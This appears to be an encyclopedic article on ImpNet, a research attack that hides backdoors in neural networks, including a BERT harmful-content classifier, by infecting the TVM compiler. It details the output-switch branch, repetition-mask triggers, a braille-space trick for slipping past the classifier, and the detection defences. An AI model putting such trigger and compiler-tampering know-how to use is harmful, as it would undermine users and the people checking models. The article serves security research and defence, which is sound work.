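# ImpNet: backdoors inserted into neural networks during compilation

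## Neural network compilers, backdoors and the origin of ImpNet

ImpNet is an attack that hides a backdoor in a neural network while a compiler turns the finished model into machine code. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal the attacker chose; otherwise the network works normally. Earlier attacks mostly planted backdoors before or during training. Defences against them inspect the training data, the training procedure or the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), none of which ImpNet changes.

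Eleanor Clifford, Ilia Shumailov, Yiren Zhao, Ross Anderson and Robert Mullins, who worked at Cambridge, Oxford and Imperial College London, posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 30 September 2022 and revised it until March 2024. Within weeks of the first posting, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought it to a wider readership by reprinting the abstract in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* (Schneier, 2022). The final version is on pages 344 to 357 of the proceedings of the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), held in Toronto from 9 to 11 April 2024 (IEEE, 2024).

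### From model description to machine code

Developers build and train a neural network in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. This produces a description of the network's operations, the connections between them, and the weights. A processor cannot run a description, so the framework must supply code for each operation, usually from libraries that hardware makers tune by hand. In *TVM*, Chen, Moreau and colleagues (2018) objected that these libraries served a narrow range of server graphics processors, and that supporting each new phone chip or specialised accelerator took a great deal of manual work. They wrote a compiler to generate the code instead. TVM is now an open-source project of the Apache Software Foundation, and it is the compiler that ImpNet infects.

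A machine learning compiler translates a trained model into efficient code for particular hardware. At each stage of the translation, it converts the model into a different intermediate representation (IR), a form between the original description and machine code.

A simple example is a small image classifier that slides filters over a picture (a convolution), sets negative results to zero, combines the remaining values into one score per label, and converts the scores into probabilities. TVM first imports this model as a computation graph, called the graph IR. Each node is an operation or an input, and each edge shows which result feeds which operation. The edges carry tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several dimensions. The graph IR specifies what the model computes but not how a processor should carry out each step. At the time of ImpNet, TVM's graph IR was Relay. *Relay* (2019)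 borrows from functional programming languages such as OCaml in order to apply decades of existing techniques for analysing and optimising programs.

The compiler then rewrites the graph. It calculates in advance any part that depends only on constants, plans where to store intermediate results in memory, and rearranges data into a layout that suits the target chip. It also fuses operations. In the example, it combines the convolution and the zeroing step into a single operation, which avoids writing the intermediate result to memory and reading it back. Chen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.2 to 2 times from fusion. The new graph can look quite different from the old one but compute the same function, or nearly the same. Apache TVM's *Design and Architecture* allows for transformations that are only approximately equivalent, such as quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision.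 Even a compiler that has not been tampered with therefore produces many differences between the original model and the compiled program.

The next step is lowering, which translates a representation into one closer to the hardware. In the operator IR, each operation of the graph becomes an explicit set of loops, memory accesses and parallel threads. Chen and colleagues give the example of multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, which in its plain form takes three nested loops. To suit an accelerator that multiplies 8 by 8 blocks, the compiler splits each loop into 128 outer steps and 8 inner ones. Many such arrangements give the same product at very different speeds, and TVM searches among them using a learned model that predicts how fast each will run.

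The compiler then outputs a backend IR, the input format of a conventional compiler. For x86 and ARM processors, Apache TVM uses LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit. For Nvidia's graphics processors, it can generate CUDA, Nvidia's programming language. These conventional compilers settle the last low-level details, such as which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, and emit machine code.

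TVM could output a compiled model in two forms when Clifford's group worked on it. With ahead-of-time compilation, the whole model becomes one library of machine code, including the logic that runs the operations in order. Alternatively, TVM compiles only the individual operations and keeps the graph as a data file, which a separate runtime program interprets each time the model runs. An inspector can read a graph stored as data fairly easily, but recovering it from an ahead-of-time binary takes reverse engineering, so ImpNet uses ahead-of-time compilation.

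TVM still compiles a model in stages, from graph to operators to backend to machine code, but its graph-level representation is now Relax. According to Apache TVM's *Relax Virtual Machine*, the compiler by default turns the graph-level program into bytecode with four kinds of instruction. A virtual machine interprets the bytecode, and developers can print it as text. A different setting compiles this layer too, so that it isn't interpreted.

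### Backdoors and the earlier ways in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard account of a neural network backdoor. In its scenario, a user pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if it reaches a target accuracy on a private test set. A malicious trainer must produce a model that reaches this target but gives a different answer from an honestly trained model for every input with a secret property, called the trigger. In the paper's street-sign experiment, the trigger was a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, and the model classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. Testing did not expose the fault because a user's test pictures would not normally contain the sticker.

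*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition, in which the attacker's output appears if and only if the trigger is present. Under either definition, a backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input with small, calculated changes that fool a model without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs. An attacker has to insert a backdoor, and can choose its trigger.

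By the time ImpNet appeared, researchers had found ways in at several stages of a model's life:

- Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data, adding examples that carried the trigger and a false label.
- Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, kept every example and label genuine and controlled only which ones reached the model, and when.
- Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, a paper already in circulation in 2022, hid the backdoor in the network's architecture, where it survives complete retraining.
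- Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited the weights of a trained model directly, and their triggers worked at least 96% of the time.
- Li and colleagues took apart models that were already compiled, added a backdoor and put them back together; of 116 Android apps they examined, 54 were open to the substitution.

Since then, research on backdoors in the weights has advanced the most. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for a large class of networks, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves the model statistically close to an honestly trained one, even for an examiner who has every weight.

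ImpNet uses a backdoor design that Gu and colleagues had to give up in 2017. The obvious way to build a backdoor is to leave the honest network unchanged and add a separate trigger detector that switches the output. Their attacker could not do this because the user specifies the architecture and the trainer returns only weights. The backdoor had to fit inside the user's own network, so they used poisoned data instead. A compiler does not have this restriction, because it starts work after the user has settled the architecture and its output is full of structure that the user never wrote.

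DeepPayload inserts a backdoor into a compiled file that already exists. A developer who kept the original could compare it with the modified file and find the change. When the compiler adds the backdoor, as in ImpNet, the developer never has a clean compiled copy to compare with.

### Thompson's compiler and the data-ordering attack

The idea of a treacherous compiler is much older than deep learning. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He starts from the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version must be compiled by the previous one. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The resulting binary now contains the number, so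 the programmer can delete it from the source and define the symbol in terms of itself. Every later binary inherits the 11 from the one before, though the number no longer appears in the source.

A malicious change can survive in the same way. Thompson altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password Thompson had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so Thompson added code that detected when the C compiler itself was being compiled and inserted both alterations again. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, Thompson could restore the original source, and the login program would stay compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

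Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that no amount of checking the source code changes this. He used the C compiler as an example, but an assembler, a loader or a chip's microcode could hide the same kind of backdoor, and the lower the level, the harder the tampering is to find.

A trained model is to a machine learning compiler roughly what source code is to Thompson's compiler. People can examine the model, but the computer runs the compiled version. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, presents ImpNet as a combination of Thompson's idea and the ImpNet team's own data-ordering attack from the year before. Schneier credits the post to Ross Anderson.

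Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which shows the model a small batch of examples at a time and adjusts the weights after each batch. The method assumes that the batches are random samples, but hardly anyone checks. Shumailov and colleagues looked for genuine examples whose combined effect on the weights was close to that of poisoned ones, and trained the model on those. On a standard image classifier, the backdoor trigger then worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, with wide variation between runs, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. The code responsible could sit in the operating system, the disk or the software that draws the samples. An auditor could go through the whole dataset and find nothing wrong, just as a reader of Thompson's restored source would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in a tool that processes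 the data or source code.

The combination needed one new element because Thompson knew exactly which program to look for, while a machine learning compiler has to handle models its attacker has never seen. The Light Blue Touchpaper post proposes that the compiler detect whether a model is for images or text and use a suitable kind of trigger. The post also calls for assurance about the origin of everything in the chain, including the order of the training data.

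ImpNet reproduces only one part of Thompson's attack, the alteration aimed at the login program, but targets neural networks instead. It has no counterpart to the code that reinstated itself in every new compiler. ImpNet was implemented by changing TVM's source code, so a careful reader could in principle find the change. Thompson's full argument applies where users install a compiler as a ready-made binary and cannot tell whether it matches the published source.

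### The authors' map of the pipeline

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues mapped everything that goes into a running model to show where their attack fits among others. The map marks 24 points, lettered A to X, where an attacker could insert a backdoor, and 24 numbered points where a defender could look for one. Points A to F cover the collection and preparation of data, G the design of the architecture, H to L the compiler's work, and M to R training and the weights. Points S to X cover what is present when the model runs: the hardware, the runtime, the compiled code, the operating system and the inputs. Some attacks need two points at once. For example, one family, which exploits quantisation, enters through both the data and the training.

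| Attack | Insertion point | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (Gu and colleagues) | A | The original data |
| Data ordering (Shumailov and colleagues) | F | The sampling of training data into batches |
| Architectural backdoors (Bober-Irizar and colleagues) | G | The design of the model |
| ImpNet (Clifford and colleagues) | I | The optimisation and lowering of the graph IR |
| Handcrafted weights (Hong and colleagues) | P | The trained weights |
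| DeepPayload (Li and colleagues) | V | The compiled machine code |

The letters follow the branches of the diagram, not the order of events. The trained weights at P, for example, exist before the compiler runs at I. Point I lies between the graph IR (inspection point 11) and the operator IR (12). At that stage the model is still a graph of whole operations, so an attacker can add a detector and a switch as a few extra nodes, which the compiler will optimise and lower along with everything else. The data, architecture and weights (1 to 9 and 14 to 17) contain no sign of the backdoor. A defender has to look at the compiler's source code (10), the lower-level representations (12 and 13), the machine code (21), or the black-box behaviour of the finished model (24).

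## How ImpNet works and what its tests showed

ImpNet adds nodes that form a second path through the computation graph. Whenever the trigger is present, this path replaces the model's output with one the attacker chose in advance.

### The added branch

Every input goes both to the original model and to a detector. The detector's result is true or false, and the graph converts this into a number, Q, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The compiled program then computes:

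output = (1 − Q) × the model's answer + Q × the attacker's answer

The formula does the work of an "if" statement using only multiplication and addition, which are common in neural network graphs anyway.

In a made-up example, an image classifier has two labels, tabby cat and lion, and gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). The attacker's chosen output is (0, 1). Without the trigger, Q is 0 and the output is 1 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0 × (0, 1), which is the model's own output. With the trigger, Q is 1 and the output is (0, 1), which gives lion a probability of 1. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated the same switch on a real classifier, which labelled a photograph "tabby, tabby cat" before they added the trigger and "lion, king of beasts" afterwards.

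ImpNet doesn't change the model's output on clean inputs, because for those it only multiplies by 1 and adds 0. A backdoor in the weights has no such guarantee, since the same weights handle both the normal task and the trigger, and learning one can reduce accuracy on the other.

"Unaffected" here means that the output matches that of an honestly compiled model, which already differs slightly from the output in PyTorch. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three unmodified compilers, including TVM, and compared the outputs for 100 inputs before and after compilation. Every compiled model's outputs differed from the original's by less than one millionth, and no predicted label changed.

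Retraining does not remove the branch because retraining changes weights, and the branch has none. Its detector compares input values with one another according to a fixed mask, and the attacker's answer is a constant. A user who retrains in PyTorch works on a copy that never contained the branch, and the infected compiler adds the branch again the next time the user compiles. Even if someone could retrain the compiled version, the backdoor would still work, because all the weights come before the switch and the program multiplies the model's answer by zero when Q is 1.

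However, retraining can change which label the attacker's output corresponds to. A constant that selects the fifth label produces "lion" only if the fifth label is still "lion" after retraining.

Clifford and colleagues state that ImpNet can survive retraining, but they describe no experiment that tested this. The closest measurements come from Bober-Irizar and colleagues, who put three kinds of backdoor into a standard image classifier, reset all the weights to random values and retrained it on a dataset of faces. The backdoors from poisoned data and from handcrafted weights disappeared, but the one in the architecture still cut accuracy to about an eighth of its normal level when the trigger was present.

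ImpNet avoids two weaknesses of their design because its switch acts on the final output. Their design fed its signal into the middle of the network, and in some versions the later layers learned to cancel the signal, particularly if it also fired on ordinary training images. The attacker also could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, because they did not know what weights the later layers would have.

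In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) likewise explain that such backdoors persist because the routing is part of the graph's connections, not the learned parameters. They cite an experiment by Langford and colleagues in which an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after a full reset and clean retraining, compared with less than 2% for a BadNets backdoor.

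### The trigger condition

The detector responds to a pattern of repetition, whatever the repeated content is. The attacker's secret is the trigger mask, a sequence of ones and zeros. Let the input be x(1), x(2), … x(N) and the mask s(1), s(2), … s(M), where M is much smaller than N. The trigger is present if there is some value A, and some shift Δ between 0 and N − M, such that for every i from 1 to M:

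- x(i + Δ) = A wherever s(i) = 1
- x(i + Δ) ≠ A wherever s(i) = 0

The detector slides the mask along the input and fires if, at some position, every 1 in the mask covers the same value and no 0 covers that value.

Clifford and colleagues' poster for the 2024 conference has a short example, with the mask 1001001 and the phrase "and it works and is versatile and".

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
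|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input | and | it | works | and | is | versatile | and |

Here A is "and", and Δ is 0. The words under the zeros can be anything except "and". Extra words before the phrase don't prevent a match, because they only increase Δ. An extra word inside the phrase does. In "and it works and is very versatile and", the last "and" moves to the eighth place and "versatile" ends up under the final 1.

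The condition does not fix A in advance, so "Tea it works tea is versatile tea" matches the same mask. The detector also does not need a list of possible values, because if the mask begins with a 1, A must be whatever is in the first position under the mask. The detector then has to compare the other positions with that value.

This freedom solves a practical problem for a malicious compiler. A program called a tokenizer prepares text for a language model by cutting it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replacing each with a number. This usually happens before the text reaches the compiled model, so the compiler can't determine which number stands for "and". With a mask it doesn't have to, because any number repeated at the right spacing will activate the backdoor. The attacker needs to know how the tokenizer divides text only when writing a passage that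 contains the trigger, and can repeat a different token each time without changing the infected model.

For images, the mask has a height, a width and three layers, one each for red, green and blue. The detector slides it across the picture in two directions and checks each colour for its own repeated value. The condition is otherwise the same.

### Three ways to carry the trigger

Clifford's group tested two triggers for text and one for images. The text model was a classifier that flags harmful content.

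In the first demonstration, the repeated token was "and". The input was a threat to blow up buses and train stations, written as one long sentence with eight "and"s, and the classifier flagged it as harmful. The October 2022 version of the paper by Clifford and colleagues shows that they changed the input only by adding a comma before "and smile". A comma is a token, so it widened one gap between "and"s from five tokens to six and completed the pattern. The classifier then reported no harmful content.

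The second demonstration used a passage about beatings from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Clifford and colleagues replaced eight of its spaces with the blank braille character, which looks like a space in many typefaces. Each replacement joined two words, such as "two" and "more", into a string that the tokenizer of Google's language model BERT did not recognise, so the tokenizer substituted its placeholder for unknown text. The eight placeholders were the repeated value. The gaps between them were 9, 2, 2, 6, 1, 4 and 9 tokens long, so the whole pattern covered 41 tokens. The "and"s in the threat had the same spacing, so one mask worked for both passages.

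Spacing out "and"s takes some writing skill, but the resulting text contains nothing unusual. Hidden characters work in any existing text, though a defender who looks for odd characters can find them more easily.

For the image trigger, Clifford and colleagues chose a 10-by-10-pixel patch on the cat's front left foot, where the colours hardly vary. They used the patch's average red, green and blue values as the three repeated values. Where the mask had a 1, the pixel got exactly the average, and where it had a 0, the pixel differed from it by one step, the smallest change the image format allows. The altered foot looks the same as the original. A second, high-contrast version that anyone can see activated the same infected model, because the detector checks only which values are equal. Clifford and colleagues call the faint version imperceptible based on the pictures themselves, and report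 no test with human viewers.

### How hard the trigger is to guess

Clifford and colleagues measure how hard a trigger is to guess by its entropy, the number of yes-or-no guesses that someone who knows the style of trigger but not the mask would have to get right. If all possible triggers are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of how many there are.

For the text trigger, they assume that two "and"s never stand side by side, and that the defender already knows how many gaps there are and how long the longest is. They also assume that every gap length up to that maximum is equally likely. In the example there are seven gaps of one to nine tokens each, which gives:

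9⁷ = 4,782,969 possibilities, or about 22.2 bits

(The authors describe the exponent as the number of "and"s, but both passages have eight repeats, and the exponent is the number of gaps between them, which is seven.) The calculation assumes that the defender knows the number of gaps and their maximum length. A defender without that knowledge would have more possibilities to consider. Even so, the authors judge 22 bits sufficient only against "a casual defender".

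A trigger also has to be rare in ordinary text, or users would set it off by accident. Entropy alone cannot show that a trigger is rare, because words in real sentences are not spaced at random. The ImpNet paper therefore reports a search for the pattern in a copy of Wikipedia, which found no match. The paper does not specify whether the search covered every repeated token, as the detector does, or only "and". If it covered only "and", it left out more frequent tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are more likely to fall into the pattern by chance.

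The image trigger is far harder to guess. The patch has 10 × 10 pixels with three colour values each, and each of the 300 values either equals the repeated value for its colour or does not:

10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits, or 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities

This holds if the attacker picks the mask at random. A regular pattern such as a checkerboard would use as many pixels but be much easier to guess.

### Attack success and accuracy

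Clifford and colleagues measured how often triggered inputs produced the attacker's output and how much accuracy the backdoored model lost on clean inputs. For both images and text, ImpNet's attack success rate was 100% and its accuracy loss was 0%. The researchers compared these figures with results from earlier papers, including the following for image models. Brackets show the lowest and highest values each paper reported, and a negative loss means that accuracy rose.

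| Backdoor | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (Gu and colleagues) | 92.7% (90.3–94.2) | 2.4% (−2.5 to 13.6) |
| Data ordering (Shumailov and colleagues) | 45.1% (16.2–91.0) | −0.7% (−2.0 to 1.4) |
| Architectural backdoors (Bober-Irizar and colleagues) | 89.1%, counting any wrong answer | 1.5% |
| Handcrafted weights (Hong and colleagues) | 98.8% (96–100) | 1.2% (−1.0 to 3.4) |
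| ImpNet (Clifford and colleagues) | 100% (100–100) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.0) |

The authors urge "some caution" in reading the numbers, because the papers used different base models, datasets and trigger styles. The attackers also had different powers. The attacker in the Shumailov group's paper could only reorder genuine training examples, while ImpNet's attacker controls the compiler and can rewrite the graph at will.

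Two earlier attacks also average 100% success with no loss of accuracy in the paper's full comparison. They are TrojanNet, which uses a separate small network to recognise the trigger, and a weight-editing method by Goldwasser and colleagues. The October 2022 version describes ImpNet as performing perfectly "unlike most previous backdoors". The final version drops "most", which makes the claim too strong.

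Neither the early versions of the paper nor the final one states how many inputs the authors tested or which datasets they used to measure success and accuracy. This omission would be serious for most backdoors, because a trained network recognises a trigger only approximately. Its measured success rate is therefore an estimate, and 100% on ten images would be much weaker evidence than 100% on ten thousand.

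With ImpNet the gap matters less, because both figures follow almost directly from the design. If an input satisfies the detector's exact rule, Q is 1 and the program outputs the attacker's answer. Otherwise, Q is 0 and the model's answer passes through unchanged. The tests could still have exposed a programming error, or clean inputs that happened to contain the pattern. Beyond that, they confirm that the program works as designed. The 100% figure also depends on the trigger reaching the detector intact. JPEG compression, for example, slightly alters pixel values and could destroy the image trigger.

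In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues also reached 100% success, though their result was much less certain in advance. They trained models whose backdoor was inactive until an unmodified compiler rearranged the arithmetic. The attack had to amplify rounding differences of less than a millionth until they changed the model's answer. For each of six models, they measured success over the whole test set and found that the original and compiled models always agreed on clean inputs. These test results are the main evidence that their attack works, whereas most of the evidence for ImpNet comes from the graph itself.

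Clifford and colleagues describe the extra branch's effect on running time and resource use as negligible, but give no measurements. The claim is plausible for a large model, because the detector only compares input values with one another, while the model puts the input through many layers of multiplication.

### The timing variant

All these results come from the branch in the graph IR. Clifford's group also designed a version for the operator IR, where the compiler can specify that two pieces of code run in parallel. One thread would run the original model and write its answer to the output. The other would check the input for the trigger. If it found the trigger, it would wait for the first thread to finish and then overwrite the answer with the attacker's.

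This design was meant to make the backdoor harder to find by static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The outcome would depend on which thread wrote last, so the code would contain no formula that visibly chose between two answers.

The timing variant did not work in TVM because the ahead-of-time compiler turned parallel loops into serial ones, so the two threads could not run at the same time. In October 2022 Clifford and colleagues called this "merely an implementation issue" and saw no reason in principle why the method should fail. They had not produced a working version when they published the final paper in 2024, so the variant remains a proposal without test results.

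## Whether a backdoor added by the compiler can be detected

Clifford and colleagues conclude that a defender can reliably detect some backdoors, including ImpNet, only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. ImpNet does not exist before compilation, and afterwards it is a small part of a large machine-generated program. It is easiest to see during compilation, while the extra branch is still a few separate nodes in the graph.

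### Checks that miss ImpNet

Most backdoor defences examine the training data, architecture or weights, none of which ImpNet changes. Clifford et al. therefore argue that the main families of defence would not work against it, but they report no experiments testing those defences.

Chen and colleagues provide some experimental support with backdoors that become active only after compilation. They ran four detection tools on the uncompiled models and got scores close to those of clean models, while models with an ordinary backdoor looked clearly more suspicious. Their attack still needs specially prepared weights. ImpNet should be even harder to find before compilation because its attacker does not touch the uncompiled model.

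Trigger reconstruction tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model's behaviour. Neural Cleanse, as Childress and colleagues describe it, searches for the smallest change to the input that consistently produces a particular wrong label. It makes a small change, checks whether the output has moved towards that label, and continues in whichever direction helps. With ImpNet, the output doesn't show whether a change has brought the input closer to the trigger, because the backdoor's trigger detector produces only 0 or 1. An image that meets 299 of the 300 conditions gets the same result as one that meets hardly any. The search is also hard to run, because the uncompiled model has no trigger to reconstruct and a compiled model usually lacks the code for calculating how each input value affects the output.

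Childress and colleagues also describe formal verification tools, such as Marabou, which can prove that no change to a given picture below a small set size alters the model's answer. In principle this suits ImpNet's image trigger, which alters pixel values only slightly. However, a proof about the original network does not apply to the compiled program, and the computation required rises steeply for models of modern size.

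Metamorphic testing, a way of finding bugs in compilers, does not detect the backdoor. The tester rewrites a model without changing what it computes, for example by adding a step that multiplies by 1, then compiles both versions and checks that their outputs match. An infected compiler adds the same backdoor to both versions, so their outputs still match. Both give the model's normal answer unless the input contains the trigger, in which case both give the attacker's answer.

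### Inspecting the machine code

Clifford and colleagues also examined the compiled program, which has to contain the backdoor. They compiled a BERT model for x86 processors with an infected copy of TVM and opened the result in Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool from the US National Security Agency. Ghidra translates machine code into a form closer to source code.

The main routine still ran its parts in the same order, but one of the functions it called had grown by about 600 lines, from roughly 12,000, and now called three additional functions. The whole model was several tens of thousands of lines long.

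TVM names functions after the operations they perform, and the names of the three new functions referred to a sliding window, equality tests and "any". These operations nearly describe ImpNet's detector, so an inspector who knew about the attack could look for such names. Finding them would not prove that a model had a backdoor, because a model without one can use the same operations. The names may also be missing from a precompiled model. Even in the program that the researchers examined, Ghidra could not find proper names for 114 functions.

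A user of an infected compiler has no clean version to compare with, so an inspector has to recognise the branch as suspicious. Childress and colleagues cite a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious part added to a network.

Childress and colleagues recommend automating the comparison. Developers would save a reference copy of the model's graph, and a program would check the exported graph against it for extra branches or unexpected operations. With ahead-of-time compilation, an inspector would first have to reconstruct the graph and then allow for all the changes an uncompromised compiler makes.

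### Searching for the trigger

A defender who cannot read the program can try to guess the trigger. The text example leaves about 4.8 million patterns to try for someone who knows its style and parameters. At 1,000 inputs a second, this takes about 80 minutes:

4,782,969 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 4,783 seconds ≈ 80 minutes

This is a calculation from the published parameters, not an experimental result. The defender would put each pattern into a passage that the model normally flags as harmful and check whether the model still flags it.

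The search takes much longer if the defender also has to guess the number and length of the gaps. Ten gaps of up to 12 tokens each would give about 62 billion patterns, which would take about two years to try at the same speed, or a week on 100 machines. An attacker might also use a different style of trigger. The text trigger is therefore hard to find mainly for defenders who don't know what kind of trigger to look for. Even defenders who know the style of the image trigger could not find it by trying every pattern, because with a random mask this would take more than 10⁷⁰ years at a trillion images a second.

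### Adding noise to the input

Clifford and colleagues accept that JPEG compression or random noise could disable this version of ImpNet, because the detector requires exact equality. They give no measurements, but a rough calculation shows why this should work for images. If about 150 of the 300 colour values have to match exactly, and noise leaves each one unchanged nine times out of ten, the chance that all 150 stay unchanged is 0.9¹⁵⁰, or about one in seven million.

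A defender can also detect an attack by running the model twice on each input, first with the input unchanged and then with faint random noise added to it. A clean model should usually give similar answers, whereas a triggered ImpNet model would give the attacker's answer the first time and its normal answer the second. The two runs must be separate, because a compiler that combined them into one program could add the backdoor to the combined version.

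This check doubles either the running time or the hardware needed. The paper describes it as suitable for systems that need high assurance, but probably too demanding for uses such as consumer smartphones. The paper does not estimate how often noise alone would change the answer of a model with no backdoor and cause a false alarm.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, analyse a related defence that averages the model's outputs over several noisy copies of the input. They prove that any two inputs closer than a chosen distance then get nearly the same result, even if the model's maker was malicious. A small distance should be enough to cover ImpNet's faint image trigger. The guarantee does not cover triggers that change the input by more than the chosen distance, and increasing that distance makes the model less accurate.

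Text is more difficult because words, unlike pixels, cannot take a small amount of noise. Adding or removing a word would often break the pattern, as the single comma in the first demonstration suggests, but might also change the meaning.

Clifford and colleagues reply that an attacker could design sturdier triggers that survive noise and compression, but they did not build any.

The authors' claims about detection became weaker between the preprint that Clifford and colleagues released in October 2022 and the final paper:

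| Subject | October 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the backdoor in machine code | "intractable" | "intractable in general, but possible with prior knowledge of the precise attack" |
| Processing inputs before they reach the model | The trigger is "very robust"; only complex, secret processing might stop it | JPEG compression or random noise could disable this version |
| Running the model with and without noise | Could stop the image version, at "a crippling cost" | Comes at a "significant cost", but may suit high-assurance uses |
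| Chance that a defender finds the trigger | "extremely unlikely" | "unlikely" |

The preprint already included the two-run check. The main change in the later version is that it no longer dismisses the check, and it concedes that noise can also disable the trigger. In both versions, the introduction calls finding the backdoor in the machine code the defender's "only hope", although the paper later describes the two-run check. In their 2025 survey, Childress and colleagues repeat the stronger position that detecting the trigger requires reverse-engineering the machine code.

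### Comparing the compiled model with the original

A defender who still has the uncompiled model could run it alongside the compiled one and compare their outputs. Given a picture of a cat that contains the trigger, the original would output the label "tabby cat" and the compiled model "lion". This check would also work against more robust triggers, because the original has no backdoor to activate. Clifford and colleagues do not discuss this defence.

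The comparison has to use the inputs that the system receives in operation, because ordinary test data does not contain the trigger.

Chen and colleagues did not test live comparison as a defence, but their measurements suggest how well it could work. For clean models compiled with unmodified compilers, the predicted labels before and after compilation agreed on 99.94% to 100% of test inputs, depending on the model, compiler and hardware. The labels can differ when the top two scores are almost equal, because a tiny rounding difference can change which is higher. They searched for such inputs for the 100 most-downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found them for 31.

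A monitor that compared only labels would occasionally raise false alarms. Comparing scores should avoid most of them, because compilation without a backdoor barely changes the scores, whereas ImpNet's backdoor replaces them entirely when triggered.

The main drawback of running both versions is the extra computation. Speed is one of the main reasons to compile a model, and the original is usually slower, so running both would more than double the computing time. Many phones cannot run the original at all without conversion. An operator with a server could instead store the inputs and later run a random 1% of them through the original. This would have only a 1% chance of catching a single use of the trigger, but a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 uses. The operator would learn of the attack only after it had happened.

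Someone who downloads a precompiled model may have no original to compare it with. The two-run noise check is more practical for them because it requires only the compiled program.

Another possible method is to monitor the model's internal layers. Clifford and colleagues reject it because an infected compiler could falsify the layers' outputs too, but the version they built does not do this. In that version, the original model still processes a triggered picture normally before the switch discards its answer. A monitor with access to the last layers might therefore notice that they indicated "tabby cat" while the program's output was "lion".

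### Backdoors with proofs of undetectability

In the ImpNet paper, "blackbox-undetectable" means that the trigger is too hard to guess in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues use stricter, mathematical definitions. They call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from an honest one. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two models apart even with a complete description of them, including every weight.

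A short search can find ImpNet's text trigger, so it does not meet the black-box definition of undetectability. The image trigger comes much closer to meeting it if the mask is random, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. Neither trigger is white-box undetectable, because the compiled program contains the detector and its mask.

One of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues is laid out similarly to ImpNet. It adds a checker alongside any classifier. The checker reads one part of the input as a message and another as a digital signature, and overrides the classifier's output if the signature is valid. Checking a signature requires only a public key, so the model never contains the secret key needed to produce one.

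An inspector who read this model could find the checker but could not produce a trigger, and neither could someone who had collected many triggered inputs. With ImpNet, however, anyone who extracts the mask from the program, or works it out from a triggered passage, can write new triggers.

Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that are white-box undetectable in certain networks with one hidden layer. The malicious trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. In one version, telling these numbers from untampered ones would require solving a lattice problem of the kind that much post-quantum cryptography relies on.

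Bogdanov and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extended this kind of result to deep networks. Bogdanov and colleagues set three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix, A, that compresses n input values into a smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

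The trainer chooses a secret list, z, of +1s and −1s, and generates A so that Az is unusually close to zero. For any input x:

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

Adding z to an input barely changes the first layer's result, so the network's final output barely changes either. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who doesn't know z cannot feasibly find two different inputs with such similar outputs.

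The backdoored and honest models are also statistically close. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between them is at most √(m/n), which shrinks as the first layer compresses more. This bound limits how well any test can tell the models apart, even with unlimited computing power, whereas the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues apply only to efficient tests.

These guarantees come with restrictions that ImpNet does not have. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues needs a particular kind of network, and it makes different inputs look alike to the model without letting the attacker choose the output. ImpNet can force any fixed output and, in principle, work with any model that the infected compiler handles, but there is no proof that a careful reader of the machine code will miss it.

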